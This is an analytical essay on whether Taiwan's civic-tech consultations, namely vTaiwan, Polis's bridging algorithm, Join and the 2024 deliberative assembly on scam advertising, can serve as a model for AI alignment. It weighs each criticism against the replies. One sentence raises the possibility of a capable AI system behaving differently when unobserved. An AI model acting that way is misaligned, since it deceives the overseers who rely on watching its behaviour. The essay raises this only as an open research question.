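# Taiwan's digital democracy as a template for AI alignment: the criticisms and the replies

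## How Taiwan's civic technology became a proposal for aligning AI

Since 2014, volunteer programmers and government officials in Taiwan have used online consultation to help write policy, mostly on digital matters such as ride-hailing and financial technology. Their best-known process is called vTaiwan. Audrey Tang, a programmer who became Taiwan's first digital minister, argues that the same methods can help with AI alignment, which means getting an AI system to act as people intend and in line with their values. The economist Glen Weyl and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that runs public consultations on new technology, make the same argument. Some critics think vTaiwan achieved too little even as a policy tool. Others argue that no consultation, however well run, could make an AI system safe.

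### From a protest to a ministry

Kao Chia-liang and others founded g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a community of civic hackers, in 2012 because they were unhappy with the government's digital services. They copied data from official websites, whose addresses end in gov.tw, and published clearer versions at matching addresses ending in g0v.tw. According to *The Life of a Digital Democracy*, a chapter of *Plurality* (2024), some of these versions became more popular than the originals, and a few ministers adopted the improved designs. Weyl and Tang, who wrote the book, are two of the method's main advocates.

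In the spring of 2014, students and activists occupied Taiwan's parliament for about three weeks to stop a trade agreement with China. Hundreds of g0v contributors helped broadcast and document the occupation, which became known as the Sunflower Movement. Half a million people marched on 30 March, and a week later the speaker of parliament accepted the protesters' demand for a review procedure before any such agreement could pass. The government then looked for a better way to talk to young people. Participedia, an online catalogue of participation projects, traces vTaiwan to a request that the minister Jaclyn Tsai made at a g0v hackathon in December 2014. This is probably why some accounts date vTaiwan to 2014 and others to 2015, when the consultations began.

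vTaiwan has four stages, which vTaiwan's *Where do we go as a society?* (2023) lists as proposal, opinion, reflection and legislation. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Trailblazers of digital participation*, a briefing from a German foundation, shows what happens in each. At the proposal stage, g0v facilitators define the topic and contact the people it affects. The opinion stage takes place online, where anyone can respond, and may run to several rounds. For the reflection stage, the organisers hold a public meeting at which officials, companies and citizens work through what the online stage turned up. Legislation means turning the outcome into a draft bill or regulation, as happened with the rules for Uber that made vTaiwan famous. Tang has since asked that people label the published diagram of this process "circa 2016", because practice has moved on.

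The government launched its own platform, Join, in 2015. Career civil servants run it, whereas volunteers run vTaiwan, and it takes petitions on any subject, including non-digital ones. If a petition gathers 5,000 signatures, the responsible agencies must give a reasoned reply, though they can refuse the request. vTaiwan has no such rule, and the government can decline to discuss a topic there. In August 2022 Taiwan created a Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA), with Tang as its first minister.

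### How Polis finds agreement

Much of the interest in vTaiwan as a template is in Polis, the software used in its opinion stage. Colin Megill and friends built Polis in Seattle after the Occupy Wall Street protests and the Arab Spring. It is in effect a survey that the respondents write themselves. An organiser posts a question and perhaps a few opening statements. Each participant sees one short statement at a time and votes agree, disagree or pass. Anyone can add a statement for the others to vote on.

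Participants cannot reply to a statement, but those who dislike it can vote against it or write a better one. In MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018), Tang reasoned that trolls lose most of their motivation when they cannot answer anyone.

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), who make the software, explain its statistics in detail in *Polis*. The votes go into a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, with agree recorded as +1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0. Most people vote on only some of the statements, so Polis fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements, a cut-off that Small and colleagues admit is somewhat arbitrary.

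A conversation with 150 statements gives each participant a position in 150 dimensions, which nobody can visualize. Polis therefore uses principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the directions along which participants differ most, and keeps the top two. If people who agree with statement 4 nearly always reject statement 9, votes on the two statements hold much the same information, so one axis can represent both. The result is a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike appear close together.

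Polis finds groups on the map using k-means clustering, which sorts points into a chosen number of clusters so that each point is closer to the centre of its own cluster than to any other centre. It tries two to five clusters and keeps the number that gives the tightest and best-separated groups. Each group is a set of people who voted alike in that conversation, regardless of their party, age or occupation.

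In the last step, Polis ranks the statements. For each group, it estimates the chance that a member agrees with a given statement. It then multiplies these estimates, so a statement needs support in every group to score well. Advocates use the term "bridging statement" for one that wins agreement from groups that otherwise disagree.

Suppose that a conversation has split into two groups, of 200 and 100 people, and that everyone votes on two statements:

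| Statement | Group 1 (200 people) | Group 2 (100 people) | All 300 people | Group rates multiplied | With Polis's smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% agree | 15% agree | 68.3% | 0.1425 | 0.148 |
| B | 65% agree | 70% agree | 66.7% | 0.455 | 0.451 |

A wins a plain count by 205 votes to 200. Multiplying the group rates gives B a score about three times as high as A's, because the small group's dislike of A lowers A's product.

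The last column includes a detail of the real formula. *Group Informed Consensus*, published by the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit that maintains Polis, confirms that the groups' agreement rates are multiplied, but estimates each rate as (agrees + 1) / (votes + 2). For statement A that gives 191/202 × 16/102, and for B 131/202 × 71/102. The extra 1 and 2 hardly matter with hundreds of votes, but they do early on, when a group may have cast two votes on a statement or none. With no votes the estimate is one half, and a couple of early votes cannot push it all the way to 0 or 1.

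Apart from the smoothing, the size of a group has no effect on the score, so a group of 20 that rejects a statement lowers its score as much as a group of 2,000 would. This is deliberate, because the Computational Democracy Project wants one small, united group to be able to keep a statement from the top, as a guard against the tyranny of the majority. The project also warns that the scores can change a good deal depending on how the software draws the groups. The formula covers only the people who take part, so if a section of the public stays away from a conversation, it forms no group and its objections don't lower any statement's score.

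### The claim about AI

The connection to AI became explicit in 2023, when Konya, Turan and colleagues described vTaiwan as a "local alignment system" in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*. They use "alignment system" for any arrangement that finds out what people want and then acts to bring the future closer to it, and "local" for one that covers only part of humanity. Neither of their examples involved aligning an AI system. vTaiwan aligned government policy on Uber, and the United Nations mission in Libya, which they give the same label, used a similar tool to consult Libyans during ceasefire talks.

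They list as a separate key claim that such systems can also align AI. They call this use promising but "remarkably nascent", and describe their proposals as sketches or hypotheses. They also say the whole approach depends on people taking part voluntarily and understanding what effect their votes will have, since otherwise the votes don't show what people want. The paper is best read as a case made by practitioners, because Konya's company, Remesh, makes the tool from the Libyan example and another co-author was at CIP.

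Meanwhile, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) was putting the idea into practice through alignment assemblies. In the form CIP promotes, these are public deliberations about how AI should behave or how society should govern it. CIP's *We should all get to decide what to do about AI* explains that "alignment" refers to bringing technology into line with collective values, and "assemblies" to bringing ordinary people together to talk. CIP wanted to take the results directly to AI companies and policymakers within months, and lined up OpenAI and Anthropic as its first partners.

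Tang began the project with CIP in March 2023. On 25 May, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs announced in *The Ministry of Digital Affairs has Partnered with the International Organization* (2023) that it had become an official partner to address the "Alignment Problem" of AI. CIP's own post lists Tang, the minister, as a member of its assemblies team, so Tang was on both sides of the partnership.

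Tang's argument has since grown more ambitious, and it depends on a distinction between two kinds of alignment. Vertical alignment means that one AI faithfully serves the person or organisation it works for (its principal). Horizontal alignment means that many AIs and many people can live together without conflict. An AI could be vertically aligned and still do harm. For example, two perfectly obedient systems that work for rival companies might wreck something that both companies' customers rely on.

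In *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Tang objected that a few companies now choose the training data, set the objectives and decide in private what counts as aligned. Tang proposed giving communities that power, partly through small local AI systems that each serve one community. Tang concluded that Taiwan has "built and tested a model system for broader democratic AI alignment".

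Whether that is true depends on which of three different things it means.

One idea is that public deliberation can choose the values an AI system should follow. CIP and Anthropic tried this in a project in which about a thousand Americans helped write a set of principles, and Anthropic trained a model on them. In 2023 vTaiwan joined an OpenAI programme to look for guiding principles for AI where human rights meet local law and culture. Speaking to TIME, Tang argued for this approach as an alternative to "a few engineers in the top labs deciding how it should behave". Judging it requires knowing who took part and whether the principles they chose changed how the trained model behaves.

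Another version of the claim is that deliberation can produce rules about AI, for governments to enforce on the companies that build it and the people who use it. Taiwan's 2023 assembly was mostly of this kind, as was the 2024 assembly on scam advertising, which is the main evidence in Tang's AI Frontiers essay. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies*, the 2023 assembly adapted the vTaiwan process to generative AI and covered copyright, compensation, bias and public services, with the results meant to feed into policy over the following year. The 2024 assembly led to a law about online advertising, but the law did not change how any AI model behaves. Taiwan's record bears most directly on this version of the claim because vTaiwan's purpose was to make rules.

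The boldest version of the proposal is that these methods make AI itself safe. Tang has come close to saying this, listing vertical risks that run from flattery and addiction to AI out of human control and then saying that they "can be easily rectified by relying on thick horizontal relational fields". The proposed mechanism is a bridging algorithm like the one in Polis. Tang's favourite example is Community Notes on X, where a note appears under a post only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. A developer could use similar ratings to train an AI model, rewarding answers that opposing camps find reasonable. This would push the model towards answers that people approve of when they see them. Whether it would restrain a capable system that behaves differently when unobserved is a much harder question, and vTaiwan never tested it.

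Tang sometimes makes a narrower argument. In an interview for the AI Now Institute, Tang (2026, *Democratization*) said that in Taiwan "we do not talk about future extinction risk" and spoke instead about the fraud people face now. That is an argument for better rules, and someone could accept all of it while rejecting the claim about safety.

### The criticisms

Many of the people who criticised vTaiwan were judging it as a way to make policy and had nothing to say about AI. Applying their complaints to AI alignment is an inference, and a stronger one for some versions of the claim than for others. Five of the criticisms are practical:

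- The exercises were too few and too small to show what the method would do on questions that matter to a whole country, let alone to the users of an AI system.
- Participants selected themselves, which favoured educated people who were at ease with technology, so their agreement may not be the public's.
- The government could ignore the results, which led the legislator Jason Hsu, who had helped to set vTaiwan up, to call it "a tiger without teeth".
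- Too much depended on one minister, Tang, and few governments have anyone similar.
- The threat from China gave Taiwanese citizens and officials an unusual reason to cooperate, and other countries may not be able to reproduce it.

The sixth criticism is that an AI system may not do what citizens want, even if they agree completely on what it should do. This criticism is theoretical and would apply even if Taiwan had done everything right.

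## Who took part, and what the government did with the results

Admirers and critics of vTaiwan both say that about 200,000 people took part, roughly 1% of Taiwan's population of 23 million. That is probably too high, because Participedia's *vTaiwan* (2021) gives 200,000 as the size of the mailing list and notes that not everyone on it takes an active part. Single consultations were far smaller. About 450 people joined the one on online alcohol sales, and Participedia cites a 2017 study that found between 350 and 2,300 participants in vTaiwan's Polis discussions. For the Uber case, g0v's *vTaiwan project (info) page* (2018), a draft that volunteers wrote for the project's website, claims more than 4,000. The Uber consultation came before the 2017 study, so the two figures probably measure different things.

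There were also few consultations. The volunteers had counted 26 by February 2018, and six years later *Plurality* counted 28.

### Who chose to take part

Self-selection is a stronger criticism of vTaiwan than the small number of participants. Pollsters describe whole countries from samples of a thousand, and 450 people chosen at random would have given a fair picture of Taiwan. But vTaiwan's participants chose themselves. They heard about a consultation from the mailing list, g0v's circle, contacts in a ministry or adverts on social media, and the organisers sometimes asked people they had invited to bring in others they knew. Anyone outside these networks was unlikely to hear of it. People who did hear still needed spare time, an interest in a subject like financial technology, and enough confidence to judge a long series of written statements on a screen.

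Participedia concludes that participants were probably richer and better educated than the average Taiwanese. This is a reasonable guess, but Participedia cites no survey of participants, so the size of the bias is unknown. Tang has accepted the basic point, saying in a meeting transcript on archive.tw that vTaiwan did not sample the whole population.

The bias also affected the choice of topics. According to MIT Technology Review, President Tsai Ing-wen's government used vTaiwan only for the digital economy because people who care about such issues are the most comfortable discussing them online. Tang defended vTaiwan by saying that it dealt with new things that had "only a handful of early adopters". That is a fair defence for a question like how to license a financial start-up, where the people affected are few and easy to find online. It is weaker for AI systems, which affect many people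 who would never join an online consultation.

C.L. Kao, the g0v co-founder, thought the government should have tried vTaiwan on pension and labour reform, two bitter disputes of the time. It never did, so there is little evidence of how well the method works when the people who lose from a decision are numerous, angry and offline.

Weyl and Tang reply in *Plurality* that vTaiwan was always an experiment, built for a small number of committed participants. In their 2018 paper *vTaiwan*, the organisers Hsiao, Lin and colleagues also present it as a model they were still revising. But when the minister Jaclyn Tsai asked for volunteers in 2014, she wanted a platform "that the entire nation could participate in". vTaiwan fell well short of that, even if it succeeded as a smaller project.

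### What happened to the recommendations

Several critics told MIT Technology Review in 2018 that vTaiwan had too little power. Jason Hsu called it a "tiger without teeth". Kao warned that if the government kept ignoring the results, people would come to see the process as "openwashing", a pretence of transparency. Wu Min Hsuan, an activist from the Sunflower Movement, said "it needs real power" and blamed a lack of political will. Karen Yu, a legislator in the ruling party, said vTaiwan was "not a huge priority" for the government and had at times come "close to death".

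Beth Noveck, who directed a governance research centre at New York University, pointed out that most such projects around the world have the same weakness, and considered Taiwan's better established than the others. Legislators were then about to debate a bill that would have required the government to support open consultation on digital matters. In 2024, *Plurality* still listed the lack of any mandate for the government to respond as one of vTaiwan's difficulties.

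Taiwan's finance ministry had decided around 2011 to legalise online alcohol sales, but merchants, e-commerce companies and groups worried about children buying alcohol could not agree on the rules. In March 2016 the question went to vTaiwan, where participants reached a compromise within weeks: only a few approved platforms could sell alcohol, and buyers would pay by credit card and collect their orders at a convenience store, where staff could check their age. By late April the government had put this into a draft bill and sent it to parliament. Tsai then took office and withdrew every bill awaiting approval. Her government had not rejected the compromise in particular, but it had no obligation to revive the alcohol bill and did not do so.

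This case also makes it hard to interpret vTaiwan's best-known statistic. The volunteers' 2018 page says that 80% of cases led to "some decisive government action". *Plurality* says that 80% led to "legislative action", and Participedia says that the government "executed" over 80% of vTaiwan's proposals. These claims differ, since a bill that died in parliament could count under the first two but would not count under the third. None of the three sources lists the successful cases. The government could also decline a topic before a consultation began, so the 80% is a share of only the cases it had agreed to discuss.

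### Uber after the consensus

Participants in the Uber consultation began in two camps, with the anti-Uber camp about twice the size of the other, but the process produced seven statements that nearly everyone supported. Tang took the statements into talks with Uber, taxi drivers and experts. According to g0v's page, Uber accepted the consensus and the government promised to turn every item into regulation. In a 2026 interview for Open Commons, Tang said the issue "was resolved in Taiwan within a few short months".

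The consultation took only a few months, in 2015, but the dispute continued until 2019. In February 2017 Uber suspended its service after parliament raised the maximum fine for unlicensed passenger transport to NT$25 million. It returned in April by working with licensed car-rental companies. Taxi drivers objected that these cars were effectively taxis, and in 2019 the transport ministry ruled that rental companies must charge by the hour or the day. This ended Uber's arrangement, and its drivers protested in the streets. Uber then moved its business to licensed taxis that passengers book through an app.

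Some of the consensus survived, including the idea that a driver should be able to work with several platforms. But one of the seven statements was that "the government should set up a fair regulatory regime". Both sides could agree to that in 2015 and still spend four years fighting over what was fair. A statement can score well on Polis because it leaves out what people disagree about. Anyone using the method to write principles for an AI system would face the same temptation to be vague, since a principle like "be fair" would win votes from every group but give the developer very little guidance.

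### Join and its petitions

Join, the government's own platform, is a better answer to the complaint about scale. It had nearly five million users in 2018, and *Plurality* says that about half the population has used it and that it averages 11,000 visitors a day. Its users are older and less technical than vTaiwan's. It also has more force than vTaiwan, because agencies must reply to petitions with 5,000 signatures.

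Join can also occasionally change the question under discussion. More than 10,000 people voted on a proposal to cane drunk drivers, sex offenders and child abusers. At first they split into those in favour, those against and those who thought caning too mild. The statements that eventually won wide support were about prevention, and officials went on to consider alcohol locks and confiscating drunk drivers' cars. Most of Join's millions of users have done much less, such as visiting the website or signing a petition, which takes a minute and involves no contact with anyone who disagrees.

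In *When does digital democracy work?*, a study of 262 petitions on the platform, Chen concludes that whether a petition changes policy depends heavily on its subject. Chen also used public documents, meeting transcripts, and interviews with officials and citizens. Citizens were more likely to succeed in "open" areas, where new issues keep appearing, and in "collaborative" ones, where the main interest groups share the government's aims. They were unlikely to succeed in "adversarial" areas, where the government and social groups conflict, or in "technocratic" ones, where experts dominate.

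That fits vTaiwan's history fairly well. The digital economy is an open area by Chen's definition, while pension reform looks adversarial. AI could fit either category. New issues appear constantly, which should help citizens, but it is mostly experts who decide how to train and test a model. Applying Chen's categories to AI is an inference, since they come from petitions to a government and not from decisions inside AI companies.

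### The 2024 assembly

Tang's strongest reply to the complaint about self-selection is the assembly of 23 March 2024, which recruited participants at random. The Ministry of Digital Affairs describes it in *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*. The organisers sent 200,000 text messages from the government's official 111 number to random phone numbers, inviting people to register for an online assembly about using AI to make information more reliable. At least one recipient doubted the message and forwarded it to Cofacts, a fact-checking service, where a volunteer confirmed that it was real.

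Fewer than one in a hundred of those contacted sent a valid reply, 1,760 people in all. From these the organisers chose a group that matched the population by gender, age and region. 447 people attended, in 44 online groups. Twelve of the groups were for people who worked in digital industries, some of whom the organisers had approached through companies and social networks.

In AI Frontiers, Tang described the participants as "mirroring our entire population by age, education, region, occupation". The ministry's figures do not support this for education. About 88% of participants had at least a college degree. About 93% needed a computer or the internet at work, although the organisers had aimed for little more than half. Invitations were sent at random, so nearly everyone with a mobile phone had the same chance of getting one, but people chose whether to reply.

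Participants received a handbook with arguments for and against each proposal, and watched two short videos. They then discussed the proposals in two sessions, while software managed the speaking time and encouraged quieter members. Each group sent questions to a panel of experts. The participants answered the same survey before and after, rating each proposal from 0 to 10, and the ministry counted a score of 6 or more as agreement:

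| Proposal | Agreement afterwards | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should bear primary responsibility for information integrity | 85.3% | −3.2 |
| The government should bear primary responsibility for it | 86.2% | −1.0 |
| The government should heavily fine platforms that harm it by misusing AI | 85.5% | −4.4 |
| The government should suspend AI systems that break the standards until they pass a review | 83.5% | −6.9 |
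| Platforms should disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 55.6% | −27.5 |

The question at the top of the agenda was whether to rely on platforms or on the government. The percentages in the first two rows are so high that at least 71% of participants must have agreed with both statements, so most people wanted both. This shows broad goodwill towards regulation but gives little guidance on its form. The last row is more impressive. Support for compulsory disclosure fell from above 80% before the discussion to barely over half afterwards, a change that an ordinary opinion poll would have missed.

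Tang's account of the assembly is different. In the Open Commons interview, Tang said one table proposed labelling every advertisement "probably a scam" until the advertiser signed it digitally. Another wanted platforms to be jointly liable if someone lost money to an unsigned advertisement. A third idea was to slow foreign platforms' connections by 1% a day if they ignored this liability. According to Tang, each idea won more than 85% approval and became law within a couple of months. None of them appears in the survey results that the ministry published, though individual tables may well have discussed them. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* doesn't list scam advertising among the four topics either. Liu (2024), in *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, gives 85% as the level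 of support for stronger self-regulation by platforms.

About 88% of participants wanted the government's AI evaluation centre to test language models for information integrity. At a meeting that April, AI companies "expressed a positive attitude" towards submitting their models, but this did not commit them to doing so.

### Would the law have passed anyway?

Taiwan enacted the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act in July 2024. AmCham Taiwan's *Taiwan Grapples with Intensifying Cybercrime* says the act mainly targets large advertising platforms. They must remove fraudulent advertisements quickly, verify who their advertisers are and publish a transparency report every year. Baker McKenzie's *Taiwan* says the ministry designated four foreign operators in September 2024 and told them to name a legal representative in Taiwan.

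Some version of this law would probably have passed without the assembly. Yu (2024) writes in *Taiwan Counters FIMI* that the government and parliament turned towards fighting fraud in 2022. Taiwan had already ordered platforms in 2023 to verify anyone advertising financial products. Reuters journalists who read Meta's internal documents attribute the wider 2024 rules to regulators' frustration with Meta, which had asked for more time and then done too little (Carrier Management, 2025).

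The Executive Yuan's own explanation that November, *全民反詐打擊詐騙 共築信任社會* (2024), credited the new cabinet's determination and support from all parties rather than the assembly. The ministry's report on the assembly said only that the results "correspond to" a draft the cabinet had recently proposed.

Public opinion was also clear. The Taipei Times (2024) reported a National Taiwan University study in which 80% to 90% of Taiwanese supported laws against disinformation on social media platforms. Tang argues that the assembly mattered because it showed legislators that no amount of lobbying could justify a refusal. It may have strengthened the resolve of a few legislators, but with this much public support already, it is hard to see whom it needed to persuade.

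### What the law has done

The law has changed how platforms behave. Meta's staff calculated that a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement would exceed the company's total profit in Taiwan, and Meta hurried to verify its advertisers. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that when a reporter later tried to place a test scam advertisement on Meta's platforms, the system blocked him from targeting Taiwan or Singapore, which both require verification.

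Actual fines have been modest. Meta paid about $590,000 for four violations in 2025. SETN's *涉違詐防條例挨罰千萬 Meta：逾99%時限內處置完成* reports that the ministry fined Meta NT$5 million twice in one day in August 2026, once over the labelling of AI-generated images of people and once over its handling of scam advertisements. Meta replied that it deals with more than 99% of reported links within the required 24 hours. Opposition legislators want larger penalties. They complained in SETN's *詐騙2年狂撈1643億！藍營批Meta賺黑心錢 曝數發部每案「平均罰3.1萬」* that people had lost NT$164.3 billion to scams in two years, and that fines averaged only NT$31,000 a case.

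Tang wrote in AI Frontiers that "by 2025, the scam ads were gone". The ministry reported falls nearly that large, of 96% in advertisements for investment scams and 94% in those impersonating someone. In Meta's own tests, verification immediately cut scam advertisements by up to 29%. The larger falls came over a longer period, in which the ministry also built an AI system to scan advertisements and a website where citizens could report them. The 2026 fine over scam advertisements shows that some were still getting through.

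Losses have fallen too. 魯闍 (2026) reported in *數字會說話！「打詐有成」兩年財損狂降71% 一頁式購物暴增733%成新威脅* that monthly losses to telephone and internet fraud were 71% lower than in August 2024, and losses to fake investments 89% lower. Losses to fraudulent shopping pages rose by 733%, though they were still only about 9% of the total. Banks had also begun to question customers making suspicious transfers and to act faster on suspicious accounts, so the fall can't be credited entirely to the advertising rules. The police also began publishing these monthly figures only in August 2024, just after the law passed, so the series has no earlier months for comparison. Chua (2026) reported in *Over $410m lost to scams in first half of 2026* that Singapore's losses also fell, from over S$500 million in the first half of 2025 to S$410.6 million a year later. That is some reason to think that verification helps, however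 a country comes to adopt it.

Part of Taiwan's gain came from shifting harm to other countries. Meta's documents show that when its system blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, it showed the same advertisements more often elsewhere. Meta's staff recognised that this moved the harm along with the revenue. The 447 participants could not have been expected to foresee this, and the people who saw the extra advertisements took no part in the deliberation. A community that set rules for its own AI system could shift harm to outsiders in the same way, and agreement among its members would not reveal it.

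### Can language models remove the limit of scale?

Assemblies like this one stay small because it is expensive to recruit participants, run the groups and read everything people write. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that language models can now do much of this work. A model can prompt people to reflect before they post, moderate thousands of conversations at once, and group and summarise the results. Adding a participant then takes a little more computing time rather than hours of a facilitator's work.

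This would have helped vTaiwan, which depended on a few tired volunteers and has begun to use language models for summaries. It would not reduce self-selection, because however many comments a model can process, they all come from people who chose to write. People who distrust AI may be even less willing to take part.

Another problem is that language models often underrepresent minority views in the summaries they write. Enríquez and colleagues acknowledge this, citing several studies that found it both in summaries and in the text that models learn from. This is a serious fault for a method built on bridging statements. In Polis, a small group can lower a statement's ranking by voting against it. But if a language model condenses ten thousand comments into two pages and drops the objection of fifty people, the votes won't show the omission, and the official who reads the summary will see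 more agreement than there was.

Organisers can reduce the risk by treating the summary as a draft. They could ask participants to vote on each of its claims, then count the votes separately for each group, as Polis does. The fifty people could then reject a summary that left them out, provided the software recognised them as a group and they came back to vote.

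## Whether the model depends on Audrey Tang and on Taiwan's situation

Better software will not help much if Taiwan's model depends on having a minister like Audrey Tang. Tang joined the cabinet in 2016 as a minister without portfolio (one with no department), moved to the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) when it opened, and left in May 2024. Huang Yen-nun then ran the ministry until Lin Yi-jing took over in September 2025, so there is now some evidence of what lasted after Tang left.

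### What outlasted the minister

Tang has admitted part of the problem. In an August 2025 interview with Richard Haddock, a doctoral student in public administration, Tang said that under ministers without portfolio, "projects often fade when a new minister arrives". The post came with no budget, and Tang remortgaged a house and paid for official travel. Each minister also reshaped the work to suit themselves. For example, Jaclyn Tsai had run online rule-making, and Tang added more deliberation to it.

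Tang replies that MODA turned these personal projects into public infrastructure, with budgets that run for several years. Once parliament has approved such a budget, the next minister is committed to finishing the work. This is a good argument that the computer systems will last, but a weaker one that consultation will, because a budget for completing a platform doesn't oblige anyone to ask the public a new question.

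MODA's work since then fits that distinction. Huang still praised digital democracy, telling the RightsCon conference in February 2025 that it had won Taiwan more diplomatic space, according to Focus Taiwan, the English service of Taiwan's Central News Agency. Under Lin, the ministry has continued the Civic Tech Pilot Field, a scheme from Tang's time that pairs programmers with local governments. This year it chose four of 29 teams, which are building disaster tools such as a platform for managing volunteers and relief supplies (MODA 2026). MODA has also published a collection of Taiwanese text for training AI models. In these projects citizens help build a service or supply its data, much as g0v did in 2012, but nobody asks them to settle a disputed policy.

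vTaiwan has lost more. People Powered's *vTaiwan's hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI* describes a group with no direct government support, five to seven active contributors and about 50 participants at each event. In December 2024 it held one on the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, the law that Tang presents as the great success of that year's assembly. The organisers thought that anger about fraud had crowded out concern for human rights while parliament was writing the law. They then submitted a proposal through Join, like any other petitioner, and gathered enough signatures to require a response. They also took their work on AI to the National Human Rights Commission, which used some of it in its advice on Taiwan's AI bill. This is real influence, though much less direct than in 2016, when ministries turned vTaiwan's conclusions into draft bills.

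The decline began too early for Tang's departure to explain it. The number of consultations rose only from 26 to 28 between early 2018 and 2024. Unless the two counts used different rules, vTaiwan had almost stopped producing consultations of its original kind while Tang was still in the cabinet. *Plurality* attributes the decline to the heavy workload for volunteers, the narrow range of topics, the lack of any duty on the government to respond, and the pandemic, which ended face-to-face meetings but came too late to explain the decline in 2018 and 2019.

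Sam Robbins, who worked for Taiwan's Open Culture Foundation, had noticed the slowdown by 2022. In *Let's Stop Calling Taiwan a "Digital Democracy"*, Robbins wrote that vTaiwan had had few successes like Uber since, because the system was complicated and needed a lot of public input. Robbins also complained that foreign admirers hear only about the successes. Most projects proposed at g0v fail, without government support, outside money or press coverage. Robbins did not discuss AI, but the warning applies to anyone who treats the Uber case as typical.

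MODA commissioned a study of how far governments can rely on volunteers. For *Civic Technology and Its Role in Digital Democracy* (2024), Liu and Chiang interviewed members of nine civic technology communities and projects in Taiwan, Japan and South Korea. They found that g0v's loose structure lets it survive the loss of any one member. But unpaid work makes it hard to keep experienced people, and when a prominent contributor leaves, it "inevitably affects the community". They also warn that partnerships with government are vulnerable to changes in political will. vTaiwan has had trouble both keeping experienced volunteers and maintaining political support, and having Tang in office solved only the second problem.

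### The Participation Officers

Join, which opened before Tang became a minister and is run by career officials, has lasted better. Tang told Haddock that some recent petitions had reached hundreds of thousands of signatures, whereas a few thousand used to be a lot.

Tang's office designed the network of civil servants, called Participation Officers, that supports Join. Premier Lin Chuan approved the network in November 2016 and ordered every agency to appoint at least one officer. *The Missing Half of Open Government* (Berman, Lin and Griffin, 2025) describes how it works. Each month, officers from 32 ministries vote on which petitions deserve a workshop, and ministries can also propose problems of their own. The officer in charge then spends one to three months interviewing the petitioner and the other people affected. At the one-day workshop, petitioners, officials and companies work on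 the problem together while a team broadcasts the discussion.

Between 2015 and 2020, Join received 9,228 petitions, 210 of which reached 5,000 signatures, and officials held 80 workshops. The best-known case began in 2017, when a designer petitioned against the "explosively user-hostile" tax-filing system. Over four workshops, taxpayers, designers, contractors and officials made paper models of a better one. The government launched the new system before the 2018 tax season, and in a later poll 77% of online filers said they finished within 20 minutes.

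This is the strongest answer to the claim that everything depended on Tang. The government hired no new staff, the order came from the premier, and the skills belong to people who stay when ministers leave. Robbins, who doubted much else, named the officers as one of the impressive things about Taiwan. However, Berman and colleagues think the network suits problems that are not heavily disputed. Few people will defend a bad tax form. A ministry could probably use such workshops to improve a public chatbot, but deciding which values the chatbot should express would be much more contentious. (This extension to AI is an inference.)

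It is also unclear how much deliberation the officers still organise. Tang said that during the pandemic the officers spent more time explaining policy and countering rumours than running discussions, because the government was popular and had already set its goals. Asked about the years since, Tang said the network "stayed strong", and cited the ministries' acceptance of open data and a national plan for open government. Those are signs of a more open civil service, but they don't show that petitioners still get workshops. Berman and colleagues' figures and cases all come from 2020 or earlier, when Tang was in the cabinet.

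### The threat from China

The argument that Taiwan is a special case rests on several local conditions. The Sunflower occupation gave officials an urgent reason to listen. President Ma Ying-jeou's approval had fallen to 9%, so, as Tang put it, "Anything with legitimacy above 9% met little resistance." g0v already had programmers who could build the tools. Many of the movement's facilitators had learned their skills a decade earlier in a government youth programme. China's claim to the island also gave people who disagreed about almost everything else a shared reason to protect their democracy.

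Weyl made much the same argument in a 2024 TaiwanPlus interview, *Is Technology at War With Democracy?* He said that Taiwan's existence depends on being a democracy and its livelihood on technology, so the Taiwanese "had to make them work together". He offered the result as an alternative for Western countries, where he thinks technology and democracy are in conflict. But if Taiwan succeeded because it had no choice, a country that has one may not make the same effort. Weyl did not say what would replace that pressure.

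Taiwan has another advantage in PTT, a popular online forum with no shareholders or advertisers. Tang told the writer Jasmine Sun that PTT never had an algorithm pushing posts at its users, and that civic infrastructure of this kind helped Taiwan avoid the polarisation seen elsewhere. A health official also spotted an early warning about Covid-19 on PTT on 31 December 2019, The Conversation reported. A country copying vTaiwan could install Polis in an afternoon, but it could not quickly build a forum that people trust.

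Tang replies that the threat makes Taiwan's task harder. In an August 2025 conversation on archive.tw, Tang said that Taiwan had been the world's top target for foreign disinformation for about twelve years, and that its people "grew more resilient the more we received those external attacks". If the methods work under these attacks, they ought to work in calmer places too.

That would follow if the attacks drove the Taiwanese apart, but Plurality cites an experiment by the political scientists Bauer and Wilson which found that foreign manipulation did not deepen partisan divisions in Taiwan and tended to unite people against the interference. Tang agrees, saying of the rival camps' flags flying side by side at the 2024 protests that "pressure makes diamonds". So although Taiwan is a hard place to keep false stories from spreading, it is perhaps an easy place to find common ground, which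 is what Polis is meant to do.

The threat from China can't be the whole explanation. China was just as close in 2014, when Ma was very unpopular, and in 2018, when Tang thought that populism and disinformation were putting the unity of old and young at risk. Sara Newland, a political scientist at Smith College, told TIME that digital democracy may have helped to make Taiwan well governed, but that it may also have appeared because Taiwan was already well governed. Weyl and Tang accept in *Plurality* that it will take decades of research to establish what caused what.

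Tang also conceded to Haddock that the methods work best when a problem is urgent or when nobody knows who is responsible for it, as with Uber in 2015. When a problem is neither urgent nor ambiguous, Tang said, "civic engagement adds little value." Plenty of countries without a hostile neighbour have urgent and confusing problems too. AI seems to be both urgent and ambiguous, although no world authority is ready to act on what the public decides.

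A model that relies on urgency may stop working once the urgency passes. By April 2021 Taiwan had recorded only 12 deaths from Covid-19, but it did much worse later, when vaccination mattered most. *Plurality* says this may mean that crises produce the cohesion behind Taiwan's best results, and that more work is needed to make the effects last. This is the closest Weyl comes to replying directly to this criticism, and he wrote it with Tang.

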